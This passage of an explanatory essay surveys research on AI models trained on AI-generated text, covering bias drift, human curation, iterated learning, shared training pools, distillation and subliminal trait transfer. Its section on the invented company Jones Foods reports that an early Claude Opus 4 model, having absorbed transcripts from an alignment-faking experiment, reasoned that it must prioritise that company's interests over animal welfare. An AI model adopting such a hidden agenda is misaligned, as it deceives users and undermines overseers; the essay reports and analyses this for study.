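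To measure bias, the researchers gave the model unseen human biographies and asked it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared how often the model identified it correctly for men and for women. They then squared the differences and averaged them, so the gender gap is a score, not a number of percentage points. They also tracked the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

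| Round | Gender gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gender gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real biographies) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

In the seeded arm, the gap rose from 13.2 to 20.4 by the fourth round. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, so it strengthened associations that the human biographies already contained. The variety of vocabulary changed only slightly in most professions, which makes this a fairly clean case of directional drift without much variance loss.

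The claim about timing is less well supported. In the first round, the gap widens while the MMLU score stays steady, as Proskurina and colleagues say. From the second round, the score falls clearly, and the gap grows most in the fourth, when the model has already lost more than eight points. In the few-shot arm, the gap rises for two rounds and then returns almost to where it began. By then the model is guessing on MMLU and is worse at recognising professions. A model that can barely distinguish nurses from physicians has less room to treat men and women differently, so a shrinking gap can be a symptom of collapse.

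Better support comes from a set-up in which each round trained a fresh copy of the model on the previous copy's text. With seeded biographies, the gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 in the first round, while the MMLU score did not fall. With few-shot biographies, the gap reached 19.7 by the fourth round, while the MMLU score fell by less than three points. However, the gap in the seeded version dropped to 14.2 in the third round and rose to 18.3 in the fourth, so a change of two or three points in a single round doesn't mean much.

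Proskurina and colleagues also cite perplexity, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded arm while the bias grew. But they measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that the text became more uniform.

An experiment with medical records suggests how misleading this can be. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained models for four generations on synthetic clinical notes, with no real ones mixed in. The models became more confident in their own text, while their perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787. Developers who test a model only on recent data, some of which earlier models wrote, may be making a milder version of the same mistake.

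### People choose, and the choices add up

The bias described so far comes from the models. People also introduce bias whenever they choose which outputs to keep. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per request, the user picks one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB has collected the enlarged pictures.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out what happens if new models train on such choices. They assume that each output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much people like it, and that people pick one of K outputs with probability

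P(pick xₖ) = exp(r(xₖ)) / Σ exp(r(xⱼ))

People therefore usually pick what they like best, but not always. If K is very large, an output's share in the next generation becomes

new share = old share × exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r))

The phrase that starts at 1 per cent, with odds that rise by a tenth each generation, follows exactly this rule. A factor of 1.1 means that people who see the phrase next to its rival pick it 52.4 per cent of the time. This slight preference is enough to raise the phrase to 54 per cent in 50 generations. With four options per choice, reaching that share takes about 67 generations.

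In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), Ferbach and colleagues prove that if models train only on chosen outputs, the expected reward rises to its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero. The reward rises faster when people like some outputs much more than others. Outputs tied for best-liked can all survive, but everything below them disappears. Selection therefore causes directional drift first and variance loss in the end. In the paper's image experiment, aeroplanes were the best-liked of ten classes, and the models produced more and more of them.

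When K is very large, t rounds of choosing and retraining have the same effect as post-training on the same preferences, with a penalty for departing from the original model that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Users who pick their favourite pictures can therefore influence future models much as paid reviewers do, although nobody chose how strong that influence would be.

Mixing human data into each round limits the process. The theorems guarantee only that the model stays within a bounded distance of the human data and that its expected reward ends up higher than that of the human data. According to the equations, if half of each round's text is human and keeps using the 1 per cent phrase at that rate, the phrase settles at 1.1 per cent. If a tenth is human, it settles at 6.2 per cent. Without human text, it keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Even a modest share of independent writing therefore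 strongly limits the effect of a weak preference.

The calculation assumes that both the human text and people's tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets tastes change along with the model. This changes where the process settles, and the paper names preference drift as a risk alongside the loss of diversity. Someone who sees warm sign-offs all day may come to find other sign-offs cold. People whose tastes have shifted this way no longer provide a fixed reference point when they choose between outputs, and asking them whether they like the output will not reveal the shift.

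### When choosing better makes things worse

The effect of human choice becomes less predictable when several models share data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image models partly on each other's pictures. Formulas stood in for the models' users, one favouring warm colours for the first model and one favouring cool colours for the second. Each model trained on 8,000 images per round, half real and half chosen.

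The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 more chosen images per round. When at most 30 per cent of the warm model's synthetic images had come from the other model, this brought it closer to its users' taste. In a setting where that share was larger, the extra images took it further away, because so many of them came from a model with the opposite taste.

Zhang and colleagues also construct a pair of caption and image models in which choosing captions backfires even though the chosen captions point in a good direction. But they calculate this effect at a balance point, and with their numbers, repeated retraining would move the two models ever further from it, so the image experiment is better evidence. A test with two small text models did not show a backfire, and each model's score on its own task barely changed.

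For culture, the result means a community that carefully selects what its model learns may still not control how the model turns out if much of the material comes from elsewhere. More careful selection can even be counterproductive, though so far this has been shown only in theory and with images of two opposed colour schemes.

Users can also shape the data by using a model less. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the GPT-2 study, simulated this in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. In their simulation, a group that the model serves badly sends fewer queries and so contributes less data. What they call preference bias increased while disparate bias decreased, and a single overall bias score could have hidden both changes.

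### What a chain of learners passes on

A bias can grow even if nobody selects anything. Researchers on the evolution of language have studied this for decades as iterated learning, in which each learner teaches the next. According to *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett used chains of learners as early as 1932 to expose hidden biases in people.

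The central theorem comes from Griffiths and Kalish (2007). As Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) summarise it in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, if each learner in a chain uses Bayes' rule to combine the evidence with its prior, or built-in preference, the chain converges to the prior.

To illustrate, suppose the office has one of two customs. Under the "Thanks" custom, 90 per cent of emails end in "Thanks" and 10 per cent in "Best regards". Under the "Best regards" custom, the percentages are reversed. Every newcomer starts out thinking there is a 70 per cent chance that the office has the "Thanks" custom. They see a single email from their predecessor, update that belief, and adopt each custom with the probability they now give it.

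If the first employee follows "Best regards", the second has a 28 per cent chance of following "Thanks", the third 45 per cent and the fourth 55 per cent. After ten handovers the chance levels off at just under 70 per cent. If the first employee follows "Thanks" instead, the chance falls to the same 70 per cent. The original custom has no lasting influence. Later learners, as Chazelle and Wang put it, are taught nothing they do not already know, and a long chain reveals only what the newcomers were already inclined to believe.

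The exact end point depends on how learners turn beliefs into behaviour. If every newcomer adopted whichever custom seemed more likely, the office would end up following each custom half the time.

Neural networks behave similarly. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten simple networks each. The networks learned one kind of quantifier slightly more easily, the kind that includes "at least three". If at least three people have arrived, that stays true when more arrive. The chains of generations started from random meanings and ended up with quantifiers of this kind, so a slight learning bias in each network was enough to shape the whole language.

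Guo and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues proves that large language models steadily amplify prior biases over generations if they learn from the examples in a prompt in a roughly Bayesian way. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) concludes that what looks like mere degradation in cultural texts can be a gradual adaptation to what is easy for models, at the expense of what suits people.

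This would partly explain why balanced articles did not keep GPT-2 balanced, since each round brought back some of what the model had absorbed before. But a chain that only returned to GPT-2's original leanings should have stopped near 46.8 per cent right-leaning articles. The first fine-tuned model was already past that level, and later ones went further.

Guo and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. One of their measures was how consistently similar meanings took similar forms. This consistency rose to 0.47 by the third generation, and a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the loop improved the text, but it then fell to 0.31.

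They then kept only the best 70 per cent of passages in each round, judged by whether another model could answer questions from them, summarise them faithfully and find them free of contradictions. This sustained the consistency, while keeping a random 70 per cent did not. The result, which comes from real language models, agrees with Riis's theorem that a demanding standard for publication can preserve structure that neutral copying loses.

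### From small models to large ones

GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B are far smaller than any current commercial model, and even the seven-billion-parameter models are small. The experiments also leave out post-training, where developers can correct known biases.

These studies can still show that a bias can grow from a balanced start, and that measures of quality or variety may not detect it. They cannot show which way a commercial model would move. If the theory of iterated learning is right, the direction depends on the learner, so other models may not shift to the right as GPT-2 did. The studies also don't show how fast a bias would grow. The phrase that reaches 54 per cent after 50 generations is at only 2.6 per cent after ten.

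Scale can also slow drift, because more data makes a learner depend less on its prior. If every newcomer in the office saw ten emails instead of one, the chance of abandoning "Best regards" at the first handover would fall from 28 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. Chazelle and Wang prove that slightly lengthening each successive learner's training is enough to keep a language going indefinitely. Commercial training sets are enormous, which is a good reason to expect slower drift than in the laboratory.

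In Riis's model, a thousand times as much text makes random changes about 32 times smaller but leaves the push from selection just as strong. Large models should therefore lose fewer rare phrases by chance than the models in small experiments did, and the remaining changes should be more consistently in one direction.

Such a shift would be harder to notice than gibberish. People who choose among outputs will throw away a page of "the president the president", but "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented immigrants" looks normal because plenty of journalists write it. No single article reveals a change in how often the phrase occurs. Human selection can even make the problem less visible by removing the broken text and keeping the slanted text that reads well.

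The shift can be detected only by counting, and whether a count reveals it depends on which generations are compared. From one generation to the next, the phrase that appears in 1 per cent of emails rises to 1.1 per cent. A researcher would need about 167,000 emails from each generation to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise by the usual statistical standard. Comparing the first generation with the one ten rounds later takes only about 1,100 emails from each, but someone must have kept those from the first generation.

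## Eight models trained on one another's text

In most of these experiments, a single model learned from its own earlier text, but a developer who crawls the web collects the output of every popular chatbot. That mixture might preserve variety, because different models lose different information. But if one company's model writes most of the text, the others might start to write like it.

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, cite a survey of 495 US companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which estimates that three providers receive 88 per cent of what companies spend on connecting their software to language models, and that one provider has 54 per cent of the market for coding. Spending is a poor guide to how much of the web each model writes, since companies leave much of what they generate unpublished and many people use chatbots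 for free. But the figures are a reason to ask what happens when one model writes half or more of a shared body of text.

### A shared pool

Liu and Han used eight open models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from six organisations. They gave every model openings of 8 to 16 words, cut from human text, and had it continue each one for up to 128 tokens. They mixed the continuations into a pool of 2,100 texts and fine-tuned all eight models on the whole pool. The fine-tuned models wrote the next pool, and so on for five generations. The researchers started each round of fine-tuning from the original models, so only the text carried over from one generation to the next.

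In the equal-share version, each model wrote 12.5 per cent of the pool. In other versions, Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote 28, 50 or 90 per cent and the other seven models split the rest evenly. Liu and Han chose Phi-2 because its text differed most from the others', so a shift towards its text would be easy to see. They ran each of these versions twice.

With equal shares, all eight models changed in the same way. They used fewer function words such as "the", "of" and "to", which fell from 211 per thousand words to 78 in one run and from 212 to 82 in the other. Their words grew longer, and their texts often ended in chains of loosely related words, such as "probably no doubt unobtainable difficult impossible" in a fifth-generation passage about a fish. None of the models began to repeat itself, and their text became harder to predict, with perplexity under an older model, GPT-2-large, rising from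 93 to 495. This directional drift differs from what Shumailov and colleagues mostly saw, which was text becoming more predictable.

Function words became rarer because of a setting that Liu and Han used to prevent repetition. It lowered the score of every token that a model had already used in a passage, which affected function words most because they repeat most often. Each new generation learned from text with fewer function words and then wrote under the same penalty. When the researchers removed the penalty, function words rose from 302 to 339 per thousand over four generations, but the models started repeating themselves. The fall from 211 to 78 therefore shows how an obscure technical choice, applied in every round, can determine which way a whole group of models drifts, but it doesn't predict what will happen to commercial models.

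### Slower, or somewhere else

To find out what effect Phi-2's share had, Liu and Han used a text encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Averaging the lists for a model's texts gives a point, and the model's points over five generations form a path. The path from the equal-share version, with one point per generation, serves as the reference. A model from another version may be further back along this path, which they call delay, or off to one side, which they call departure. Two runs of the equal-share version also differ a little, so they subtracted that difference first.

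| Phi-2's share of the pool | Delay | Departure | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, first run | 54% | 46% | 0.75 |
| 50%, second run | 57% | 43% | 1.3 |
| 90%, first run | 72% | 28% | 2.7 |
| 90%, second run | 64% | 36% | 2.5 |

At 90 per cent, Phi-2 mostly slowed the drift. The percentages somewhat overstate this because they compare squared distances. Measured as ordinary distances, the departure was still 62 per cent as long as the delay in the first run and 75 per cent as long in the second.

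There is little sign that the departure was a pull towards Phi-2. When Phi-2's share was 90 per cent, the departure pointed slightly more towards Phi-2 than towards any other model, but a second encoder did not confirm this. Compared with equal shares, no share for Phi-2 brought the other models closer to it by more than chance would explain, and at 90 per cent they ended up further away.

Liu and Han's explanation is that Phi-2 itself almost stopped drifting. When it wrote nine tenths of the pool, it drifted less than half as far as it did with equal shares, so it kept filling the pool with text from an early stage of its drift, which slowed the others. The results for two other models fit this explanation. SmolLM2 slowed only a little when it wrote half the pool, and it slowed the group less than Phi-2 did. Qwen3-1.7B kept its usual pace and did not slow the group at all. Three models are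 a small sample, but they are enough to show that a model's share of the pool does not determine the effect on its own.

### Human text in the same pool

Liu and Han also tested two versions of the arrangement in which Phi-2 writes half the pool, filling a quarter or half of the whole pool with excerpts from human-written web pages and books. They drew new excerpts for each generation. With a quarter human text, the models drifted 20 per cent less over five generations and ended 0.7 generations behind the models trained without it. With half, they drifted 42 per cent less and ended 1.7 generations behind. Almost all of the difference was delay, meaning that the human text slowed the drift but did not change its direction.

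Adding human text also left a good deal of drift in place. After five generations, the models used 79 function words per thousand with no human text, 100 when a quarter of their training text was human, and 119 when half was. Even the last figure was more than 40 per cent below the starting rate.

Human text may do more than slow the change, though. In the half-human version, function words fell by 45 per thousand in the first generation, then by 24, 13, 7 and 3. If the falls kept halving, the rate would settle at about 116 per thousand, while the equal-share version levelled off at about 74 by its tenth generation. Human text would then limit how far the models change as well as how fast, as expected when a fixed share of every batch is independent of the models. Liu and Han ran each version with human text only once and for only five generations, which is too short to tell.

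Human text used in training cannot also serve as a reference for measuring the effects of training on AI text. In their use of function words, the half-human models after five generations resemble equal-share models after about two. A researcher who had only their output would struggle to tell a short period of training on AI text from a long one diluted with human text.

The experiment differs greatly from commercial training. The models are tiny, and they learned from a couple of thousand short passages, most of which stopped mid-sentence. A filter removed repetitive texts, but no person chose what went into the pool, and people would surely have rejected much of the fifth-generation prose. Every generation also started again from the original models, so a supplier's influence could not build up over time. Liu and Han suspect that a dominant model might make the others more like itself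 if its influence could accumulate.

### Whether the models grow alike

The eight models shifted together, but whether they also grew closer to one another depends on the encoder used to measure the distance. Under DeBERTa-v3, which Liu and Han used for their main results, the average distance between models rose only slightly in the first equal-share run, from 7.7 to 8.4 thousandths. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder trained to place texts with similar meanings near each other, it fell from 101 to 21 thousandths.

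The two encoders differ mainly in how far apart they place the models at the start. As a share of the distance the models had moved by the fifth generation, the initial distance between them was 9 per cent under DeBERTa-v3 and 35 per cent under the other encoder. By the fifth generation, the distance between them was about 10 per cent under DeBERTa-v3 and 7 per cent under the other. DeBERTa-v3 picked up little of the original difference between the models, so it could show little convergence.

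Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, also found convergence, which they measured with a sentence encoder. They gave two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model different private data, science questions for one and school mathematics for the other, along with a shared collection of books. In one setting, they updated the models over 15 generations, and half of the data for each update was new text from the two models. The similarity of the models' answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the same. Without the exchange, it fell to 0.70.

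The exchange also helped the models. The science model's perplexity on mathematics fell from about 7 to about 4, while its results on science hardly changed. Without the other model's text, its perplexity on mathematics rose to about 12. Knowledge that only one developer has can therefore reach other models through published output. This is better for a rare dialect or tradition than disappearing, although every model may end up with much the same version of it.

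The models converged somewhat even without AI text. On the shared books, their similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 when they learned only from human data, and to 0.64 when they exchanged text. Different companies' models may grow alike just because they train on the same human archive.

### Many models or many sources

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) report a clearer benefit from having several models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its own part. In each of ten rounds, they shuffled all the copies' output together, divided it equally among the copies and continued training. They did this with GPT-2 and with OPT-125m, the model from the *Nature* experiment.

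A single model did best for the first two or three rounds, because it had all the data, and then deteriorated quickly. Averaged over ten rounds, four copies had the lowest perplexity on human text, and with a larger model, sixteen copies did. The sixteen copies of the smaller model began badly because each had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved as they trained on one another's text. Adding 10 per cent of the original text in every round helped the single model most but hardly changed which number of models did best.

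Some of this comes from dividing the shared text among the models. Hodel and West acknowledge that once the text is bad enough to do harm, a model that trains on a sixteenth of it is harmed less. Their best evidence that differences between models matter in themselves is a simpler test with no such division. Two identical models trained on the same data did no better than one, while OPT paired with GPT-2 did better than two copies of either. Even so, by Hodel and West's measure of variety, every group was less varied after the last round than after the first.

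Hodel and West conclude that concentration speeds up collapse, while Liu and Han find that a dominant supplier can slow drift. These findings seem to clash because concentration means different things in the two experiments. For Hodel and West, it means fewer models, each learning from different data. In Liu and Han's experiment, all eight models always learn from the same pool, and only its authorship changes. The commercial situation looks more like the shared pool, since OpenAI and Anthropic both draw on Common Crawl. Ten equal competitors would do little for variety if they all trained on the same pages. Hodel and West propose subsidising models built on less common data, such as material from minority communities, which would address this problem more directly than breaking up a large supplier.

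### Whether the sources are stable

Models rarely all learn from one another equally, so Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, treat them as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. A source with no incoming arrows never changes. Natural data is one such source, but so is a model that nobody retrains, whether or not its output resembles anything human.

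They define "collapse" as error that grows without limit compared with the error the model would have had after training on the same amount of natural data. They prove that whether a model collapses depends only on the arrows. A model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, and it collapses if it is unstable or if any chain leads to it from an unstable model. Training only on synthetic text can therefore be safe if that text goes back to stable sources alone. A model can collapse despite having plenty of natural data if it also learns from a closed group of models that train only on each other.

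Adding one training link between models can make a whole network collapse. In one of their examples, a model that nobody retrains provides training data, directly or indirectly, to four others, and none collapses. If that first model starts learning from the second, the two depend only on each other and all five collapse. In simulations of 50 rounds, the largest error stayed below 5 times the natural-data level in the original network but passed 80 times that level after the change.

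The theorem holds however small the unstable share is, but the size of the share matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a model takes a share w of its data from an isolated model that trains only on itself, and the rest from nature. With equal amounts of training data, the isolated model's error after k rounds is C × k, as under replacement, and the other model's error is roughly

C × (1 + w² × k)

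If w is 1 per cent, the error is only 1 per cent higher after 100 rounds and takes 10,000 rounds to double. A consistent shift in one direction passes to the other model more easily than random error does. If the isolated model becomes warmer by b in every round, it is 100b warmer after 100 rounds, and a 1 per cent share of its text makes the other model warmer by b.

Wu and colleagues proved their result for regression and similar statistical models and found the same pattern in small image generators, but they did not test language models. They also assume that natural data never changes, and this assumption matters most for culture. People who pick up wording from chatbots have incoming arrows too. In this theory, they could still keep the network stable if they also learned from something that no model influences. Such a source exists for facts about the physical world. For the choice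 between "Thanks" and "Best regards", it is hard to say what that source would be, because the only standard is how other people end their emails.

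## Commercial models that carry traces of earlier ones

In laboratory experiments, researchers decide which model learns from which. Companies disclose little about which models theirs learned from, so the evidence for recursive training in commercial models comes partly from the companies' own documents and partly from odd behaviour that points to an earlier model.

### Models that give another company's name

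The Chinese company DeepSeek announced its V3 model on 26 December 2024, according to AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3*. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* reports that the AI researcher Lucas Beyer asked the model to identify itself eight times the next day, and it answered five times that it was ChatGPT. TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* describes the same behaviour in the outlet's own test, and the writer says in the headline that this is all the proof they need.

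A wrong name is weaker evidence than that, because people have written so much about ChatGPT that a model might learn from human articles alone that AI assistants usually have that name. Neowin mentions that Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when asked in Chinese. That would fit a model that picks whichever name is common in the language of the question.

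DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a later model, that it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. But it noticed that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that V3 may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. If so, web crawling was enough to carry one company's output into another company's model. DeepSeek's account covers only pre-training, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's output also entered during post-training, when developers usually teach a model its name.

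Models often name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. Some named different companies under different prompts, which is another reason not to rely on the name to identify a source. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, most wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A correct name isn't evidence of independence either, because a developer can correct the name in post-training without removing anything else the model learned from ChatGPT.

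### An invented chicken company

A detail invented for a single dataset is much better evidence, because a model is unlikely to have learned it anywhere else. Anthropic reported such a case in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In an earlier experiment, researchers told a Claude model that a factory-farming company called Jones Foods was involved in its training and wanted it to play down animal welfare. They published the transcripts, and about 150,000 of them ended up in Opus 4's pre-training data.

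When testers greeted an early version of Opus 4 with "How are you?" and the experiment's special heading for private reasoning, it wrote that it had to prioritise the interests of Jones Foods. The published transcripts lacked the opening instructions that set up the fictional scenario, so the new model had learned to fill them in. Anthropic thinks the size of the dataset and its similarity to a format used later in training both contributed.

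To repair this, Anthropic trained Opus 4 on the experiment's prompts with answers based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that the transcripts had not influenced. The older model in effect served as the clean reference point. This training removed most, but not all, of the unwanted behaviour. Anthropic also ran several small experiments and concluded that the transcripts were very unlikely to have changed the model's behaviour more broadly.

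The company could no longer rely on tests related to the original experiment, because Opus 4 had already been trained on the material. It now puts canary strings, distinctive markers that a program can search for, into the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can exclude those transcripts from training. This helps only if the markers survive copying and developers look for them.

Testers could recognise the name Jones Foods at once. If the transcripts had instead made Opus 4 slightly warmer, testers could not have identified the cause from any single answer.

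### Training on model output by choice

Both cases seem to be accidents of web crawling. Developers also train models on other models' output deliberately, through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. *Agentic Large Language Models* includes a chapter on synthetic data and distillation in its graduate course.

The student may learn from the teacher's finished text or from its probabilities for each next token. The difference matters for variety. A student that reads one of the teacher's emails sees only that it ends in "Thanks", while a student with access to the probabilities sees that the teacher gave "Thanks" 30 per cent, "Best regards" 50 per cent and "Toodle-pip" 0.1 per cent. The second student can't miss the rare phrase through bad luck in sampling. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) point out in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that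 some methods keep only the teacher's most likely tokens, to save storage or computing power. This removes rare phrases such as "Toodle-pip".

DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step, shows how selective developers can be when they train a model on AI output. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), an intermediate version of R1 produced candidate solutions, and the developers kept about 600,000 reasoning examples for further training. They checked solutions with fixed rules where possible and used DeepSeek's V3 model to filter the rest. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that the developers probably filtered the synthetic data heavily and corrected some of it afterwards.

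This is much closer to Riis's normative rule, under which only text that meets a standard goes back into the pool, than to the *Nature* experiment. Developers choose this kind of recursion because it improves performance. A rule that rejects wrong sums helps keep arithmetic correct, but it doesn't preserve unusual ways of explaining a sum. V3's judgements can also pass its preferences on to the next model.

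Distillation from a competitor's model is more contentious. According to TechRadar, OpenAI reportedly said DeepSeek had used its model, and in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. The companies would have little reason for these restrictions if training on a rival's output made models worse.

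Writing style offers some indirect evidence of distillation between companies. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models and asked leading models to name the company behind each text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight developers, no judge was right more than 35 per cent of the time. The judges usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

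Kimi consistently resembles Claude, and Qwen resembles GPT, and the resemblance is probably real. A judge that recognizes three styles well will tend to assign unfamiliar text to one of them, but this alone would not explain why the same models are matched so consistently. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason, but the resemblance could also come from crawled pages containing Claude or GPT output, or from similar post-training.

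A model can also inherit another's parameters directly. The software company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) compared one-word answers from 94 models and found that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Parikh does not regard this as proof of descent. But Writer's report on the next Palmyra model names another developer's model, GLM-5.2, as its base, and a model built this way starts with whatever habits are stored in the base model's parameters.

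### A preference hidden in numbers

Whether two models share a base also affects what they can pass on through text. Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, restate the design before testing it further:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats or owls.
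2. They ask it to continue short lists of random-looking numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, students were trained on 25,800 number sequences produced by a teacher model set to favour cats. Students named the cat 87 per cent of the time when training changed only a very small add-on and left their original parameters fixed, but 3 per cent of the time when it changed all their parameters.

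The usual explanation is that the instruction to love cats also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and training then pushes the student to produce those numbers. If the student started as a copy of the teacher, adjusting its parameters to produce the numbers tends to give it the preference too. A model with different parameters needs a different adjustment to produce the same numbers, and that adjustment need not have anything to do with cats.

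The effect largely disappears when the teacher and student have different base models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student named the cat 2.0 per cent of the time before learning from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, and 1.2 per cent afterwards. The preference did not transfer in the reverse pairing either. Skills follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became much better at counting letters by learning from a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and its accuracy rose from about 27 to 60 per cent in the most successful version. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control.

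Tang and colleagues found that a student model can pick up its teacher's preference without sharing the teacher's base. With small models, 97 per cent of students that started from the teacher's base favoured the chosen animal more than every control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent of students did so, typically by less than one point.

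It is less clear how much of this would happen in commercial training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no transfer when training adjusted all the student's parameters, and concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, the add-on method. They also found that the effect depended heavily on context. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the standard opening instructions from its training, but in only 13 per cent without them. The untrained model's rate was 9 per cent.

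Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about add-ons. In their tests, full training could transfer the preference too, but it needed far more data, which commercial developers have. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full training in a small model.

Such an effect is most likely between successive models from one company, if they share a base model. A developer who trains one of these models on its predecessor's output might pass on a trait even after removing every mention of it. Number lists carry traits poorly between different companies' models, but ordinary prose may carry them better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that preferences can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Feng and colleagues report that such text keeps faint traces of the preference, which human readers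 and AI judges can often identify.

### What rising scores rule out

Despite this, models kept improving through November 2026 as AI text spread across the web, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI produces the index by combining many benchmarks into a single scale.

If AI text in the training data made models worse in general, and nothing offset the damage, these scores should have stalled or fallen. The evidence against that kind of collapse is strong, but it does not show that AI text is harmless. Developers were also improving their methods and using more computing power, and the large gains could have hidden a modest loss from AI text. Nobody has trained a second copy of a current model on a web without AI text for comparison.

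Capability scores measure little about style, values or variety, because most of the tests grade answers on correctness. A model should answer "56" every time someone asks for seven times eight, but if it also answers "a river" all 50 times someone asks for a metaphor about time, it has lost variety. That loss would not lower its mathematics score, and neither would a drift from "undocumented immigrants" to "illegal immigrants".

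But more capable models might make AI influence easier to notice. Desai and colleagues tested how often models could correctly judge both whether a person or an AI wrote a text and which of them had its ideas. The rate rose from 27 per cent for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 91 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026, closely following the Epoch index.

### How alike the models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. On a scale where 1 means the same, the average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues name shared data sources and contamination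 with synthetic text as possible causes, but they did not test either.

The similarity scores are less alarming than they sound, because answers to the same request score high even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared such answers, for instance time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some repetition remained after correcting for this. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas did.

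Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had produced them. The average was about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be one if each model's answers were entirely its own, and about 22 if it made no difference which model was asked. An average of eight therefore indicates some overlap, but the models are far from interchangeable.

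Parikh identified the exact model 92.5 per cent of the time from forty one-word answers, even though the models mostly gave the same popular answers. This is possible because each model tends to repeat its own departures from them. When asked to name a smell, for example, one model might keep saying "petrichor" where most say "lavender". If a model departs on only a fifth of the questions, forty questions still yield about eight departures. A culture that took its words from these models would still get mostly the popular answers.

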